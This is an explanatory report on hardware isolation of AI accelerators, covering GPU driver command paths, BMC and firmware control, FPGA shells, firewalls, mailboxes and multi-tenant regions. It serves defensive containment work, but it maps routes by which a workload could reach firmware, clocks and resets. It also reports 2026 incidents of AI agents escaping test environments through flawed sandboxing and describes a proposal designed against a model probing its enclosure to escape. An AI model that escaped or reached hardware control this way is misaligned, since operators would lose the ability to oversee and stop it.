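# Hardware isolation of AI accelerators: keeping workloads away from hardware control

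## What hardware control is and how an AI workload could reach it

AI accelerators are chips built to do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Others are custom AI chips or field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose logic circuits a user can rewire after manufacture by loading a configuration file. An accelerator sits in a server alongside the host (the server's main processors, their memory and the operating system) and several smaller computers that most users never see.

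Those other parts hold most of the machine's hardware control, which is the power to change firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs a device), memory maps, clocks, voltage, resets, device configuration and network settings. Hardware isolation of an accelerator means using the hardware itself to keep that power away from the workload, which is the model, program or circuit a user runs on the chip. Cloud operators want this because they rent the same machine to one customer, or tenant, after another, and a tenant who left altered firmware behind could harm the next. Models that write and run their own code add a newer reason, because both the operator and the tenant may be unable to predict what the workload will do.

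### One request through a server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a good example of a large AI server. NVIDIA (2025) lists its components in the user guide: eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, two Intel host processors with 2 TB of memory, and switch chips that connect the GPUs to one another. Eight network cards connect directly to the GPUs. Two more network cards are data processing units (DPUs), which have their own processors and can enforce rules independently of the host. A small separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), powers, resets and monitors the server.

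*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for confining dangerous models, describes how a chatbot service divides work between host processors and GPUs. The host processors take requests from a queue, spread them over the GPUs, and arrange the transfer of questions and answers between host memory and GPU memory. The GPUs do most of the arithmetic. If the model needs a database or another outside service, the host manages that access.

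To use a GPU, the host needs a driver, the software that sets up and commands an accelerator. NVIDIA's consists of a user-space driver, which runs inside the application with ordinary privileges, and a kernel driver, which runs inside the operating system's privileged core. *VUDA* (2026), a paper on sharing GPUs, explains that the user-space driver first asks the kernel driver for a channel, a queue through which a program sends work to the GPU. The kernel driver adds the channel to a list, and the GPU's own scheduler then divides time among the groups of channels on it.

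After that the kernel driver largely drops out. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, made the rest of the path visible by pausing the program each time it notified the GPU of new work and reading the commands it had just queued. The sequence runs like this:

1. The user-space driver translates the application's call, for instance an order to copy some numbers to the GPU, into GPU commands and writes them into a buffer.
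2. It adds a 64-bit entry to the channel's queue, giving the address and length of those commands, and moves the queue's counter forward.
3. It writes the channel's number to a GPU register called the doorbell.
4. An engine on the GPU fetches the entry and then the commands by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the main processor copying the data.
5. The GPU passes the commands to its copy engines, which move data, or to its compute units, which run the model's arithmetic.
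6. A last command writes an agreed value to an agreed address. When the host finds the value there, it knows that all the earlier commands in the batch have finished, and it can collect the result.

The operating system takes no part in any of these steps. The kernel driver gives the program direct access to the doorbell once, at set-up, and the program then rings it without help. NVIDIA chose this design because switching into the operating system for every submission would be slower. As a result, in normal operation no privileged software on the host reads the commands before the GPU does. Only a limit that the kernel driver set in advance or a check on the GPU itself can stop a bad command.

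Yan and colleagues found that the user-space driver can write to a channel's queue counter, which it must do to submit work. But the driver cannot directly reach the privileged region that holds the channel's saved state, including the address where the queue begins.

### Computing on data and controlling hardware

A workload computes by reading, transforming and writing values in memory assigned to it. Hardware control is the power to change the conditions under which it computes, including which memory it can use, how fast the hardware runs and which firmware the hardware uses. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool for managing its GPUs, lists several such changes. An administrator can lock the clocks, set the power limit, reset the GPU, split it into partitions, or turn on or off its error-correcting code (ECC), the extra stored bits that let memory detect or repair flipped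 bits. The manual marks all of these changes "Requires root", meaning they need full administrator rights on the host.

Multiplying matrices doesn't require hardware control, so in principle a GPU program can be denied access to clocks and resets without losing anything it needs. In practice, the separation is difficult because compute and control commands travel through the same driver and over the same link to the same chip. GPUs also lack the clearly ordered privilege levels found in ordinary processors. *GPUBreach*, a GPU security study by Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), therefore defines a party as privileged on the GPU if it can do what the kernel driver can, such as reading or writing any GPU memory or issuing control commands.

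Several parts of the server hold control in this sense.

| Part | What it can change | Who can command it |
|---|---|---|
| Host operating system and kernel driver | GPU memory maps, clocks, power limit, ECC, resets, partitions | Privileged software on the host |
| Control processors on the GPU | The GPU's start-up, resource management and security mode | The kernel driver and, for one of them, user-space software as well |
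| BMC | Server power and resets, firmware, boot settings, its own network and firewall settings | Administrators, through a separate network port or an internal link from the host |
| Network cards and DPUs | Which machines and storage the server can reach | The host or, on a DPU, software on the card's own processors |

The control processors are the least documented of these. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out their roles on NVIDIA's H100 GPU by intercepting traffic between the software and the chip and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. The GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that serves as the GPU's control plane, handles start-up and resource management and communicates only with the kernel driver. The Foundation Security Processor starts earlier and checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware before letting it run. A security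 engine called SEC2 accepts requests from user-space software as well as from the kernel driver, so the operating system does not mediate access to every control processor. It is unclear which processor sets up the GPU's protected mode, since an NVIDIA talk attributed this to the Foundation Security Processor and the company's patents attribute it to SEC2.

The BMC is furthest from the workload and can do the most. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, notes that BMCs operate separately from the operating system and allow remote control even when the system is shut down. On the DGX B300, for example, the BMC stays available even when the server cannot boot because fewer than three power supplies are working. NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* describes menus that let an administrator remotely cut the power, force a reset, replace firmware and take over the console.

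A sample firmware inventory in NVIDIA's user guide has 66 entries, and the parts that administrators can update include power supplies and the switches on the host's internal links. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, administrators can install updates through the BMC's network port or from the host's operating system. Software on the host can therefore reach the firmware, but it needs a BMC password and the update must pass a signature check.

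A DGX B300 GPU receives power limits from its own firmware, which sets the maximum, from the nvidia-smi tool on the host, and from a management channel that bypasses the host. A monitoring unit on the GPU applies the lowest of the three. If this works as documented, an intruder with root access on the host could lower the cap but could not raise it above what the firmware or the management channel allows. The "Requires root" rule would not restrict this intruder, who already has root.

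### The trusted computing base

Any claim that a workload cannot reach hardware control depends on certain parts of the system working correctly. Security engineers call these parts the trusted computing base. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software. A part is "trusted" in the sense that the isolation fails if the part fails, so designers try to keep the number of trusted parts small.

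Mickens and colleagues define the trusted computing base of their proposed system as a supervising program, the special chips beneath it, physical safeguards such as disconnecting network cables, and a detector for misbehaving models. They only partly trust the human administrators, and require them to vote on important decisions.

The list is longer for a stranger's program on an ordinary GPU server. Judging from Lin and colleagues' account, it must include the host's operating system and kernel driver, the GSP and its firmware, and the GPU's memory management unit, the circuit that enforces which addresses each program may use. The kernel driver writes the tables that this circuit reads, so an error in either the driver or the circuit could let the program reach hardware control.

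The list also depends on what the operator rents out. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for cloud operators, compares virtual machines with "bare metal", a whole physical server. According to the guide, bare metal gives tenants the best isolation, since they have no neighbours and the operator has much less access. It also costs the most, and the guide concludes that virtual machines probably meet most needs for less. But bare metal makes it harder for the operator to keep control of the hardware. The tenant runs the operating system, including the kernel driver, so neither can guard against the tenant, and the operator must rely more on the BMC, the DPU and the signature checks on firmware. This fits the guide's advice that, between tenants, operators should wipe the memory and make sure that the firmware on every device is in a known good state.

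### Three kinds of workload

How much the hardware has to do depends heavily on how much the operator knows about the workload beforehand.

With a fixed compiled model, the operator knows nearly everything about the workload. The operator picks the model, compiles it into a set of GPU programs, and tests them. Users choose only the text they type. The GPU programs stay the same from one request to the next, so they can be examined in advance.

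A GPU program supplied by a user or written by a model may not exist until a moment before it runs. NVIDIA calls such a program a CUDA kernel (unrelated to the operating system's kernel). It runs at the GPU's lowest privilege level, inside an address space that the driver set up for it. Testing individual programs gives little assurance, because these limits have to hold at run time for every program that anyone could write.

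Operators have the fewest built-in limits to rely on when a tenant runs an arbitrary circuit on an FPGA. The tenant's configuration file, called a bitstream, defines the logic, so there is no fixed instruction set to restrict, and the circuit can reach the chip's connections directly unless the operator adds a barrier. Operators usually keep a fixed part of the chip, called the shell, under their own control to provide that barrier.

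An AI model can appear in any of these settings, so it helps to distinguish its weights from the program that reads them. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model that Mickens and colleagues cite, has 405 billion of them. Weights stored on a disk do nothing until a program running on a GPU reads them, combines them with the user's input and writes out more numbers. The program treats the weights as data, and they add no instructions to it, however capable the model is.

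Weights can therefore reach hardware control only through code or interfaces that act on them. One route is a flaw in the software that loads or runs the model, if unusual values can make that software do something its makers never intended. The more obvious route is software that carries out actions specified in the model's outputs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes used in some of the company's training and testing as isolated virtual computers that "execute the actions a model wants to take". If those actions include compiling and running a GPU program the model has just written, that program is a second workload that hasn't been thoroughly tested, even if the model is fixed and thoroughly tested.

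In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026) disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws in software meant to limit their network access, while Anthropic's had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Neither company reported a failure of hardware isolation. The incidents are evidence that agents will sometimes use whatever route their software leaves open, but they don't show that agents can rewrite firmware.

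Mickens and colleagues go further and design for a model that studies its enclosure in order to escape. An operator who doesn't share that worry may still want the same barrier as protection against hostile tenants. If a GPU's limits hold against any program a hostile tenant could write, they also hold when a model writes the same program.

### Two directions of protection

Much of the published work on accelerator security concerns the opposite danger, that the host might attack the workload. For example, a hospital that runs patient records through a rented GPU may want assurance that the cloud company cannot read them. Confidential computing is the technology for this.

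According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's version assumes an adversary who may control the host's operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), tamper with traffic between host and GPU, reach the GPU's configuration through the BMC, and load different firmware onto the GPU. The system is meant to keep data secret and unaltered despite such an adversary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it does so on a more recent generation of chips. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never holds, and the links between host and GPU and between GPUs are also encrypted. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation, a signed report of the firmware and software that a device started. Model weights, prompts and answers are all within the protected area.

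None of this restrains the workload. In NVIDIA's design, the tenant's virtual machine is part of the trusted computing base and holds the full privileges needed to configure the GPU. Anyone who wants to protect hardware control from the workload has to assume that the potential attacker is running inside that same virtual machine.

The goals also differ. Confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so a hostile host can switch the machine off at any time, and its designers accept this gap. For an operator worried about the workload, the ability to switch the machine off is one of the most important powers to keep. Some mechanisms serve both purposes. For example, a GPU that accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA blocks unsigned firmware from both a dishonest cloud company and a dishonest tenant.

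## How a fixed shell guards an FPGA's connections to the host

On AMD's Alveo accelerator cards, the operator's fixed part of the FPGA, called the shell, keeps a tenant's circuit away from hardware control. Xilinx designed the cards before AMD acquired it, and many of the documents still use the Xilinx name.

Xilinx's *Security of Alveo Platform* describes a chip divided into a shell that the operator trusts and an untrusted user region. The card loads the shell from its own flash memory when the server starts. After that, users can swap circuits in and out of the user region while the shell keeps running, but nobody can change the shell. Xilinx suggests treating the shell as an ASIC, a chip with permanently fixed circuits.

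On some cards, a system administrator can replace part of the shell, though the user cannot. Xilinx's *Alveo™ Platform Loading Overview* describes "two-stage" cards, whose flash memory supplies only a thin base layer that includes the configuration port, the flash controller and the bus firewalls. The administrator then loads the rest of the shell and can later replace it to suit a different workload, which erases the old shell and the user's circuit.

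### Two functions on one card

Alveo cards connect to the host by PCIe, the standard link between a server's main processors and its add-in cards. One PCIe card can present several separately addressable interfaces, called physical functions, and the operating system treats each as a separate device. An Alveo card presents two physical functions. Linux lists a U50, for example, as two neighbouring devices with different device numbers and attaches a different driver to each.

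Almost all control of the card's hardware passes through the management function. It gives software access to the configuration port that loads circuits into the user region, the clock generators, the controller for sensors and temperature, the flash memory that stores the shell, and the controls of the shell's firewalls. According to Xilinx's *XRT and Vitis™ Platform Overview*, the management driver also loads firmware for the shell's small embedded processors, handles memory errors and resets the card.

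The user function has three address windows, one for the registers of the user's own circuit, one for the DMA engine that copies data between card and host, and one for the card's memory. The user driver allocates memory, starts transfers, queues work for the circuit and lets several programs share the card. None of these tasks requires direct access to the clock generators or the flash memory, so Xilinx could put those on a separate interface without limiting the user's computation.

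A routing circuit in the shell, which Xilinx calls the PCIe Demux, sends traffic for the management function to one internal network and traffic for the user function to another. The flash controller can be reached only through the first network. A program that can address only the user function therefore has no address that leads to the flash controller, whatever privileges it has gained in its own operating system. This protection depends on the Demux sorting traffic correctly, and Xilinx describes the circuit but provides no test or proof that it does.

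The split suits cloud operators because they can give a virtual machine only the user function and keep the management function on the host. Xilinx calls this pass-through virtualization and says it is the most common arrangement among operators that rent out FPGAs.

### Why user circuits cannot form PCIe packets

Data crosses a PCIe link in packets. Each request packet has a header that includes the type of request, the address and the ID of the function that sent it. A circuit that could write its own headers might send malformed packets that disturb the link, or packets that appear to come from the management function.

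Alveo prevents this by not connecting the user region to the PCIe link. The only buses between that region and the shell use AXI, a standard for communication inside chips in which one side sends an address and sometimes data, and the other side responds. A narrow AXI bus carries control messages and a wide one carries data. AXI has no place for a PCIe header, and a permanent PCIe block in the shell builds every packet, so the user's circuit can influence a packet's address and contents but not its format. Xilinx's compiler also checks that a user's design stays inside its region and connects to the shell only at fixed points.

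Most parts of the shell cannot start a PCIe transfer either, only respond to one. Xilinx names the DMA engine as the exception. Newer shells add a slave bridge, which lets the user's circuit read and write host memory directly. The circuit starts an AXI transfer, and the shell turns it into PCIe traffic.

The slave bridge gives a user's circuit much more reach, so it matters how the shell labels the resulting packets. The Demux sends all transfers that start on the card through the user function. The host's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory each device can reach by DMA, can then confine these transfers to memory that belongs to the tenant's virtual machine. A tenant with root access inside that machine could still misuse the card to corrupt the machine's memory. Xilinx accepts this because the damage affects only that tenant.

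### What happens when a circuit stalls

A user's circuit can cause trouble by failing to respond, even if it sends nothing improper. If a program on the host reads a register and the circuit never returns a value, the read stays open, and other traffic to the card may get stuck behind it. AMD's *AXI Protocol Firewall IP LogiCORE IP Product Guide (PG293)* (2025) describes the purpose of a firewall on the bus as keeping a fault in the user region from blocking the host's access to the FPGA.

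On an Alveo card, a stalled read leads to this sequence:

1. A program on the host reads a register in the user's circuit. The shell receives the PCIe packet and passes the address to the circuit over the AXI bus.
2. The circuit accepts the address but returns nothing. The firewall, which sits on the bus between shell and circuit, counts the clock cycles that pass.
3. When the count exceeds a set limit, the firewall stops passing further reads to the circuit.
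4. The firewall sends a valid response of its own for every read still open. The host's read now finishes normally, although the value did not come from the circuit.
5. The firewall records the cause of the block and raises an error signal that stays on until something clears the block.
6. The management driver learns of the block and notifies the user driver.
7. The user driver can reply with a request for a reset, which the management driver carries out. The host does not need to reboot.

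If nobody resets the card, the firewall goes on protecting the host's link, but the user region remains unusable.

The firewall's control registers hold the time limits as numbers of clock cycles. AMD lists separate limits for accepting an address, accepting data, returning each item of a read and confirming a write. Because the control registers belong to the management function, a user's circuit cannot extend its own time limits.

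The firewall also blocks the bus if the circuit breaks the rules of AXI, for instance by confirming a write before all the data has arrived. In that case it discards the faulty response, so the shell never receives it.

Shells with the slave bridge have a second firewall that faces the other way. If a user's circuit starts writing a block of data to host memory and stops partway, this firewall completes the transfer, which according to Xilinx protects the PCIe link from uncorrectable errors. AMD explains that each firewall reacts only to faults on the side it faces. A shell therefore needs both if the user's circuit can start transfers as well as answer them.

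The AXI firewall blocks traffic after a timeout, a protocol violation, a command from software or, optionally, an error response. It does not check whether the circuit should have access to a particular address. If a circuit reads the wrong part of host memory promptly and in the correct form, the firewall lets the request through, and only the IOMMU can stop it. The firewall protects the availability of the link, while the Demux and the IOMMU limit what each party can reach. Designers can also leave out the timeout checks or the protocol checks when they build a shell, so an AXI firewall may not catch both kinds of fault.

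The Alveo U30 carries several FPGAs, and a firewall block on one triggers a reset of them all. If an operator rented those FPGAs to different tenants, one tenant's stalled circuit would interrupt the others.

### How a request for a reset reaches the management driver

A user in a rented virtual machine cannot directly reset the card when their circuit hangs, because the management driver runs on the host. The user driver has to send a request through the mailbox, a component in the shell with one hardware channel in each direction. Xilinx's *Mailbox Subdevice Driver* describes how messages travel through it.

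To reset the card, the user runs a command-line tool, which calls the user driver. The driver writes a message with a unique ID and a reset code. It splits longer messages into fixed-size packets and sends each one only after the other side has read the previous one. The management driver receives an interrupt when a packet is complete. It reassembles the message and passes it to the routine that handles requests. If the routine grants the request, the management driver resets the card over the PCIe link, and the drivers kill every program that was using the card.

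All requests from the user side require a response, but messages from the management side do not. Xilinx chose this rule so that the two drivers could never get stuck waiting for each other. If no response arrives within 20 seconds of a request, the user driver reports an error and does not retry.

The mailbox lets an untrusted tenant send messages to privileged software on the host, so Xilinx added two protections. First, the management driver can enforce a limit on how fast packets arrive. If a tenant exceeds the limit, the driver disables the mailbox, so the tenant can no longer use it to request a reset. Only a reset from the management side restores it. Second, an administrator can tell the driver to ignore particular request codes. Xilinx's example setting turns off both resets and the loading of new circuits.

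Changing the flash memory should be harder than getting a reset, because the flash memory holds the shell that the card will load next. Xilinx distributes shell updates as signed packages. Only a system administrator can install one, using a management tool that writes to the flash memory through the management function. The new shell takes effect after a cold reboot, which fully powers off the server. *Security of Alveo Platform* states that a user in a virtual machine cannot update the flash memory.

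Xilinx's *Mailbox Inter-domain Communication Protocol* includes a code for requesting that the management driver reprogram the shell, and a later Xilinx version keeps it. Neither version explains when the driver grants such a request. The user still has no direct path to the flash controller, because the management driver would do the writing. But software on the host, rather than the card's wiring, appears to determine whether a tenant's request succeeds. The example filter setting does not cover this code, so an administrator who wanted to block such requests would have to add it.

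Another code is a request to change the clock frequency. A tenant can therefore request at least three kinds of hardware control but cannot exercise any of them directly. The management driver has to check each request correctly, so it and its host belong in the trusted computing base.

### Amazon's F2 instances

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out FPGAs in virtual servers called F2 instances, with a shell that it designed. The *AWS Shell Interface Specification* assigns the PCIe link, DMA and interrupts to the shell. The customer's part, called custom logic, connects to the shell through a fixed set of signals.

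| Signals | Which side starts or drives them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two clocks (250 MHz and 100 MHz) and a reset | Shell | Run and restart the custom logic |
| Wide inbound bus | Shell | Carries reads and writes from the instance to the custom logic |
| Wide outbound bus | Custom logic | Reads and writes the instance's memory |
| Two narrow buses | Shell | Read and set registers in the custom logic |
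| 16 interrupt lines | Custom logic | Alert software on the instance |
| Power state | Shell | Warns that the FPGA may cut its clocks or power down |
| Identity numbers | Custom logic | Let AWS check the design as it loads |
| Memory monitoring | Shell | Watches the memory controllers in the custom logic |

Customers can derive other clock speeds for their own logic, but the specification includes no signal that lets them reset the shell or change its clocks. As on Alveo, the main buses follow AXI, and the custom logic never handles PCIe packets. AWS also omits several optional AXI signals from the interface, including the one for a transfer's protection type, so the custom logic cannot label a transfer as privileged.

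Like Alveo, F2 has a management function and an application function. On a rented Alveo card, the management function stays with the host, but on F2, AWS's management tools use it from within the customer's instance to read the shell's version and error counts and to reach some registers in the custom logic. AWS does not list flash memory or shell updates among the management function's uses. The function stays in place for the life of the instance, even while the customer loads a new design.

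AWS's specification gives the custom logic 8 microseconds to complete an ordinary read or write from the instance, with a separate timer for each transaction. If the time runs out, the shell finishes the transaction itself, discarding the data from a write or returning all ones for a read. For the next 4 milliseconds, it ends every transaction after 16 nanoseconds instead of 8 microseconds, presumably to keep an unresponsive circuit from slowing down the instance. The bus may not work again until the customer reloads the design. The specification also sets a 5-second limit for transfers by a DMA engine in the shell, a feature that AWS does not currently support.

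The shell runs more checks on transfers in the other direction. If the custom logic tries to reach an address that the instance does not support, the shell returns an error to the custom logic and passes nothing on. It does the same if a transfer crosses a 4-kilobyte boundary, has the wrong length or size, or takes longer than 8 microseconds. A timeout in this direction disables the outbound bus until the customer clears or reloads the design.

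The shell ends every PCIe transaction from the instance with a normal response, so neither kind of fault shows up on the link as an error. This keeps the link stable, but software that reads a value of all ones has to check the shell's counters, which record the faults, to find out whether the value is real.

AWS instead puts the controllers for the card's memory inside the custom logic, where a customer might misuse them, so the shell monitors the ones for high-bandwidth memory. If the shell detects an attempt to reach an undefined address in a controller, it resets that bank of memory and blocks its use until the customer reloads the design. AWS's build process rejects any design that leaves the monitor unconnected, so customers cannot opt out that way.

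Such a guard can also interfere with legitimate use. In its list of known problems for F2, AWS warns customers using one version of the shell not to turn on two error-correction options, because either one causes a timeout on the monitoring connection and makes the memory inaccessible.

### What a user can still crash

Xilinx describes the limits of the Alveo design in a table comparing two ways of using a card. In the first, which it calls bare metal, users have ordinary accounts on a server without virtual machines. In the second, each user has a virtual machine that can access only the user function.

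| | Bare metal | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator trusts the user driver | Yes | No |
| Administrator trusts the management driver | Yes | Yes |
| User can crash the card | Yes | Yes |
| User without root access can crash the PCIe bus | No | No |
| User with root access can crash the PCIe bus | Yes | No |

Users can crash the card in both cases because they can always load a circuit that hangs or corrupts the card's memory. Xilinx aims only to keep the damage from spreading to the host. The "No" entries are Xilinx's own claims about its design, and it reports no tests to support them.

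The bottom row matters most for cloud customers. Xilinx assumes that bare-metal users lack root access, but a tenant who rents a whole physical server normally has it. The shell still separates that tenant's circuit from hardware control, but the tenant's software can use the management function to reach the configuration port, the clocks and the flash memory. An AI agent that gained root access on the host could do the same without breaking out of the user region.

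Driver flaws can weaken the distinction between the last two rows. AMD's *Design Advisory* (2025), published that November, lists five vulnerabilities that researchers found in the Alveo driver software, mostly in the user driver. AMD rated four of them high in severity. The fifth, rated lower, could let a user's program gain kernel privileges. On a bare-metal server, an ordinary user who exploited it could gain powers like those of root.

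The same flaw would do less harm to the operator in a virtual machine, where Xilinx already assumes that the tenant may have root access and may have modified the user driver. Taking over that driver therefore wouldn't help the tenant attack the host. Flaws in the management driver would be more serious because it processes messages from every tenant's mailbox.

### Origins and current status

The Alveo shell dates to at least 2018, when Xilinx's *Platform Overview* described a static shell with a management function and a user function. The card loaded the shell from flash memory and kept it unchanged until the next cold reboot. Xilinx had previously called the shell a DSA. The same software supported F1, Amazon's earlier FPGA service. By 2019 Xilinx was calling the user's circuit the "role", as the counterpart to the shell.

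An early version of the security documentation, by Xilinx, listed five protective features: the two functions, the separation of trusted from untrusted components, signatures on user circuits, the AXI firewall and a defined way of running work. Later versions add two more, the lack of direct access to PCIe packets and the treatment of the user region as untrusted. It is unclear whether the hardware changed or only its description.

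The patent *Interface firewall for an integrated circuit of an expansion card* claims a firewall with the same main features as Alveo's, including time limits, a record of what caused a block and a reset for recovery. A November 2020 proposal for new Alveo drivers on the Linux kernel developers' mailing list, LKML (2020), again divided the card into a shell and a user partition, with a separate driver for each function.

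The two-function design was still current in 2026. The security page is undated, but its version for the 2025.1 release of Xilinx's software differs from an older one only in the name of a command-line tool. In the 2025.2 release, the management driver still loads circuits, changes clocks and performs resets, according to Xilinx's *XCLMGMT (PCIe Management Physical Function) Driver Interfaces*. AMD's *Vitis Reference Guide (UG1702)* (2026), published in June, describes the same split between users and administrators and refers readers to the 2026.1 release.

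However, many of the cards are being discontinued. According to *Guide to Alternatives for Discontinued, Legacy, and Obsolete AMD Alveo FPGA Accelerator*, a page by the competing manufacturer BittWare, the last shipments of the Alveo U200, U250, U280 and U25N took place between March 2024 and March 2025. AMD's *Product Discontinuation Notice for Alveo and Other Accelerator Cards (XCN26004)* announced in April 2026 that the company would discontinue more Alveo models.

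The newer Alveo V80 can run without a fixed shell. In Xilinx's *AMR*, a reference design for that card, developers build one image for the whole chip instead of a separate circuit for a user region. Firmware on the card's built-in processors receives the image through the management function and writes it to flash memory. The firmware checks the image against an accompanying checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but not a malicious design, because whoever supplies the image also supplies the checksum. Xilinx chose this approach because it needs much less management infrastructure than swapping circuits while a shell keeps running. But an operator renting such a card to strangers would have to control how each image is built, because no trusted part of the programmable logic stays in place from one image to the next.

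## How user circuits are loaded, confined and removed

Partial reconfiguration replaces a user's circuit while the shell keeps running. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues, 2022), a survey of security research, describes the chip as two layers. One contains the logic, memory blocks and switches, and the other is a configuration memory that determines what those parts do and how they connect. A partial bitstream overwrites only part of this memory. If it overwrote the wrong part, it could rewire the shell and remove the barrier between the user's circuit and hardware control. Operators therefore need to control what a bitstream contains before loading it onto the chip.

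### From source code to a running circuit

On an Alveo card, a user's circuit goes through these steps:

| Step | Who performs it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the design for a particular shell | User, with Xilinx's compiler | The circuit's wires do not meet the shell's connection points |
| Check that the design stays in the user region | The same compiler | The circuit could overwrite part of the shell |
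| Sign the file | Whoever holds the signing key | The host cannot tell who approved the circuit |
| Verify the signature | Management driver on the host | The host accepts files that nobody has approved |
| Write the bitstream to the chip | Management driver | The previous circuit stays in place |
| Set the clocks | Management driver | The circuit may run too fast and give wrong results |
| Clear leftover data | Operator | The next tenant may be able to read it |

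The user writes the design in a hardware language such as Verilog, or in C++, and gives it to the compiler with a specification of the shell. The compiler needs the specification to know exactly which resources the user region contains and where the connection pins lie (Vaishnav, Powell and colleagues, *FOS*, 2020). The usual tools build each circuit as an addition to one particular shell, so every user must recompile whenever the operator updates the shell. FOS, an operating system for FPGAs, avoids this by fixing the region's boundaries and connections in advance. It also keeps the shell's wires out of the user regions, and the users' wires out of the shell, except where the two connect.

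The compiler's check on a design's placement and connections, which Xilinx calls PR Verify, protects honest users from their own mistakes. It gives the operator much less protection from a hostile tenant, who runs the compiler and could skip the check or alter the bitstream afterwards. An operator that rents to strangers would have to repeat the check or build the bitstream itself.

Amazon's F2 service gives the operator an opportunity to do this. The customer's tools produce a design checkpoint, an intermediate file that AWS uses to create the FPGA image. The finished image combines the customer's logic with the AWS shell.

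### What a signature proves

On Alveo, the file that holds the compiled bitstream also lists the circuit's components and clock speeds. A Xilinx tool can add a digital signature to the end of this file, much as Linux developers sign kernel modules. The administrator registers the matching certificate with the host's operating system, and the management driver uses it to verify the signature.

However, Linux performs this signature check only if the host runs in UEFI secure mode, in which a computer accepts only signed start-up software. Whether signing has any effect therefore depends on a start-up setting on the server, not on the FPGA card. When a tenant uses the card from a virtual machine, the host's setting applies, not the virtual machine's, because the management driver runs on the host.

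A host that controls loading can refuse a circuit file, but it still needs a way to tell which files to refuse. Xilinx therefore gives too weak a reason when it states that a tenant in a virtual machine cannot load a malicious circuit because the management driver does the loading. A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it shows nothing about what the circuit does unless the signer examined it. Xilinx lets the host add its own checks on files from a virtual machine and leaves the operator to choose them.

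Once the management driver accepts a file, it writes the bitstream to the configuration port in an indivisible operation. It also reads the target clock speed from the file and sets the clocks. The user's programs can then send work to the circuit.

### Several user regions on one chip

Commercial clouds have generally rented each FPGA to one tenant at a time. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to security and privacy concerns. They note that academic researchers have done most of the work on dividing a chip among several tenants at once.

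Ramhorst, Dann and colleagues (2025), in *Coyote v2*, describe an open-source system that supports several user regions on AMD's data-centre FPGAs. Its hardware has three layers:

- **Static layer.** This fixed part links the chip to the host and contains the controller that loads bitstreams. It passes data and commands to the other layers without processing them. Developers receive it as a finished, locked layout.
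- **Dynamic layer.** This contains shared services such as memory controllers, network connections and address translation.
- **Application layer.** This contains the user regions, each of which can hold any circuit.

On an Alveo card with a conventional shell, the shared services belong to the fixed part. Coyote v2 can replace them while the card is running. In three tests, replacing the services and user circuits together took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds, including the time to read the bitstream from disk. Reprogramming the whole FPGA with AMD's standard tool took 56 to 71 seconds. In another test, loading a single user circuit took 57 milliseconds on average.

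The tools link each user circuit to a particular set of services and check that the set includes what the circuit needs. Replacing the services also replaces all the user circuits, so no circuit keeps running after losing a service it depends on.

This flexibility also creates a risk, because anyone who can load a new dynamic layer can change address translation and network functions for every tenant on the chip. Coyote v2's software library has one command for replacing a user circuit and another for replacing the services as well. Ramhorst and colleagues say the layers support different privilege levels, but they describe no signature check on either kind of bitstream. A cloud operator would need to prevent tenants from using the command that replaces the services.

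Coyote v2 treats the user regions as untrusted. Each region has its own memory management unit, which translates its circuit's addresses and keeps the circuit out of other regions' memory. The unit keeps recent translations on the chip and gets the rest from the host driver, so the driver is part of the trusted computing base.

A second safeguard deals with circuits that request data and then fail to accept it, which could block a shared connection and hold up every other tenant. Coyote v2 gives each region a limited number of credits for outstanding requests. When a region runs out, its new requests wait inside that region until earlier ones finish. The credits are meant to keep a stall from spreading, whereas the bus firewall on an Alveo card reacts after a circuit has stalled.

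Ramhorst and colleagues tested sharing by running several copies of an encryption circuit that competed for about 12 GB per second of host bandwidth. Each region received an equal share, and the total stayed constant. The test supports the claim of fair sharing, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards hold against a hostile circuit, because all the circuits behaved properly.

### The cost of dividing the chip

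In *μShell*, Chen, Panda and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the chip each user region receives with Coyote v2 on an Alveo U280. The range in each row covers four types of resource: lookup tables (the basic logic elements), registers and two kinds of on-chip memory.

| Number of user regions | Share of the chip in each region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8–100% |
| 2 | 47.7–50.0% |
| 4 | 23.1–25.0% |
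| 8 | 10.8–12.5% |

Eight regions together contain about 87% of the chip's lookup tables, which are its basic logic, compared with 97% for a single region. The larger problem with eight regions is that a circuit needing 20% of the chip no longer fits in any one of them. According to Ramhorst and colleagues, wiring congestion limits Coyote v2 to eight to ten active regions in practice.

Regions also complicate compilation. Current tools require a separate bitstream for each combination of circuit and region, so two circuits that could each run in either of two regions need four bitstreams. FOS uses regions with identical layouts, so one bitstream can work in several regions, and neighbouring regions can combine to hold a larger circuit.

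### How μShell links regions

μShell, which Chen and colleagues presented at the OSDI systems conference in July 2026, extends Coyote v2 so that an application can spread its parts over several regions. Two applications can also take turns using the same part. Both features require controlled connections between regions that earlier systems kept apart or wired together permanently.

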